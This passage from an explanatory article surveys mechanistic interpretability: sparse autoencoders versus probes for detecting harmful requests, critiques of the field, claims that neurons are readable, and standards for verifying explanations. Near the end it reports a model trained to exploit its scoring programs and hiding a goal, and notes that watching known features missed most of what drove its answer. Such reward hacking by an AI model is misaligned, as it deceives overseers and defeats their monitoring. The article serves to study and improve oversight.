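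Google DeepMind's interpretability team had published less encouraging results in March 2025. It tested whether sparse autoencoders help to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised in ways that the training examples did not cover. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's activations with weights learned from labelled examples, worked almost perfectly. Detectors built from a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on the disguised requests. The team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025 it said it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific problems with whatever method works best.

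DeepMind's results are strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders as detectors when labelled examples are available. They are weaker evidence against using autoencoders to explain how a model computes something. A probe can find information that the model barely uses, as Balogh and Jelasity's classifier did in their chess models. Training a probe also requires knowing what to label.

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a broader case against the field in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that complex systems such as brains and weather can rarely be reduced to a short list of parts and rules, and that any description of a huge network simple enough for people to understand would leave out much of what makes it work. They also argued that more than a decade of promising methods had produced few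 practical results. For example, DeepMind researchers took months to trace how a model with 70 billion weights answers multiple-choice questions, and their explanation held only partly when the answer labels changed. Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred to study and control larger patterns of activations, such as those associated with honesty, without tracing individual neurons.

The addition study partly supports critics of interpretability. A written program needs two short formulas to add numbers of any length, whereas the graph of how the model computes one two-digit sum contains several parallel paths and many features. A diagnosis or a legal argument presumably involves far more. But the critics object mainly to complete explanations, and an investigator can find one harmful mechanism and confirm it by experiment without understanding the rest of the network. Explanations based on larger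 patterns can also be wrong or incomplete, so people have to test those too.

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, had already conceded part of the argument that month. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he wrote that interpretability is unlikely to provide high confidence that a model is safe, and that no other known method can provide it, so he recommended using interpretability alongside other checks. This is sensible as long as the checks do not all miss the same faults.

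Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who said in October 2024 that he did not expect people ever to be able to interpret what happens inside neural networks, for fundamental reasons. He hoped AI systems could instead reach their answers through separate steps that people can interpret. A model can already do this for a sum by writing 36 + 59 in Python and having a computer run it.

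### The claim that networks are already readable

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged one of the field's main assumptions in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped popularise the cat-and-car neuron as an example of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. He now argues that it detects V shapes, which occur in cats' faces and in car fronts seen from an angle. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

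Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes a second example from the essay. A neuron in a large language model responded to the letters "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Cammarata decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found that both also involved "pr" words. He argues that neurons usually start with one concept and expand to related ones. A neuron for "iy" grew to include "diy" and then "do it yourself".

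Cammarata supports this with two estimates. In 2023, his project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 of them. In Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, a preliminary audit found one main meaning for about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately). About 7% had two related meanings, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

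With a sample of 500, chance would move the 70% by only about four points either way. The larger uncertainty is over what counts as one meaning. A person who sees "iy" and "do it yourself" can call them one branching concept or two separate ones, and the percentage depends on that choice. The 2023 project used a demanding test, scoring each description by how well a language model could use it to predict the neuron's activity. Mowshowitz points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison.

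Nanda made a similar objection. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he found the work interesting but thought its definition of a single meaning was too loose, and he did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper was still to come. On 6 November, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *AI's black box may not be so black after all* that South African experts considered the findings unverified. A good independent check would be to ask people who have not seen the neurons' activations to use the descriptions to predict when each neuron will respond to new text.

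If the claim holds up, researchers could often study the network's own neurons instead of a substitute that might work differently. Arithmetic is encouraging because Nikankin and colleagues had already found readable patterns in individual neurons. But labels for individual neurons don't yet explain what the neurons do together. Someone who knew that one neuron responds to totals near 92 and another to totals ending in 5 would still have to find out how the model combines them. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's related worry that a harmless-looking neuron for pointed objects could serve a harmful purpose in combination with another neuron.

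### What an engineer would need

Engineers rely on source code because the computer carries out the instructions written in it. An explanation of a network is separate from the network, which computes what its weights determine even if the explanation is wrong. A survey of the field that the University of Oxford announced in November 2026 proposes judging explanations by how accurately and completely they describe the network's computation, whether the findings are consistent and can be verified by tests, and how easily people can understand them. It adds that understanding a model does not by itself make it safe.

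A researcher could write the explanation as a program, run it on all 10,000 two-digit sums and compare its answers with the model's. Agreement on correct answers would prove little, because any working method gives those, so errors are more informative. A missed carry would turn 36 + 59 into 85, and so would a rough estimate that is too low. But a low estimate could also turn 32 + 51 into 73, and that sum has no carry to miss. If the program predicted which sums the model gets wrong and what wrong answers it gives, that would be much better evidence than a plausible graph of one sum.

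Most tasks have too many possible inputs to test them all, so the explanation would have to support a proof or at least a strict limit on the error. Gross and colleagues found with tiny networks that whatever an explanation leaves out weakens the guarantee, and the unexplained part of a commercial language model is far larger. Even a substitute that chose the same token as the original 99% of the time, independently at each step, would reproduce a 200-token answer only about 13% of the time.

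An engineer also needs to know what a change will affect. A programmer who edits a shared function can search the code for every place that uses it. Lindsey and colleagues looked at texts in which the "6 plus 9" feature was active and found that it contributes to sums, journal references and tables of astronomical measurements, but this method cannot show that they found every use. Changing the feature to fix an addition error might also change dates in a bibliography.

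An explanation of a network applies only to the version that people studied, so new weights raise the same problem. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) tried to reuse what they had learned about one network in another. They trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers, worked out its algorithm and copied its weights into a larger network, which they then trained mostly on subtraction. The larger network used the copied parts for both addition and subtraction. This resembles reusing tested code, except that further training can change the copied weights, so someone has to check them again.

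Explanations can be useful well before they meet these standards. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes an image classifier that relied partly on noodles to tell woks from frying pans. The researchers predicted that adding noodles to a picture would mislead the classifier, and it did 45% of the time. They could confirm this fault without understanding the rest of the network.

Showing that a network has no other faults is much harder. When the model trained to exploit its scoring programs recommended chocolate for soup, the features that Lindsey and colleagues had linked to its hidden goal contributed to the answer, and suppressing them changed it to vegetables. But the graph showed stronger paths to "chocolate" that did not involve those features. An inspector who watched only those features would have missed most of what led the model to its answer.
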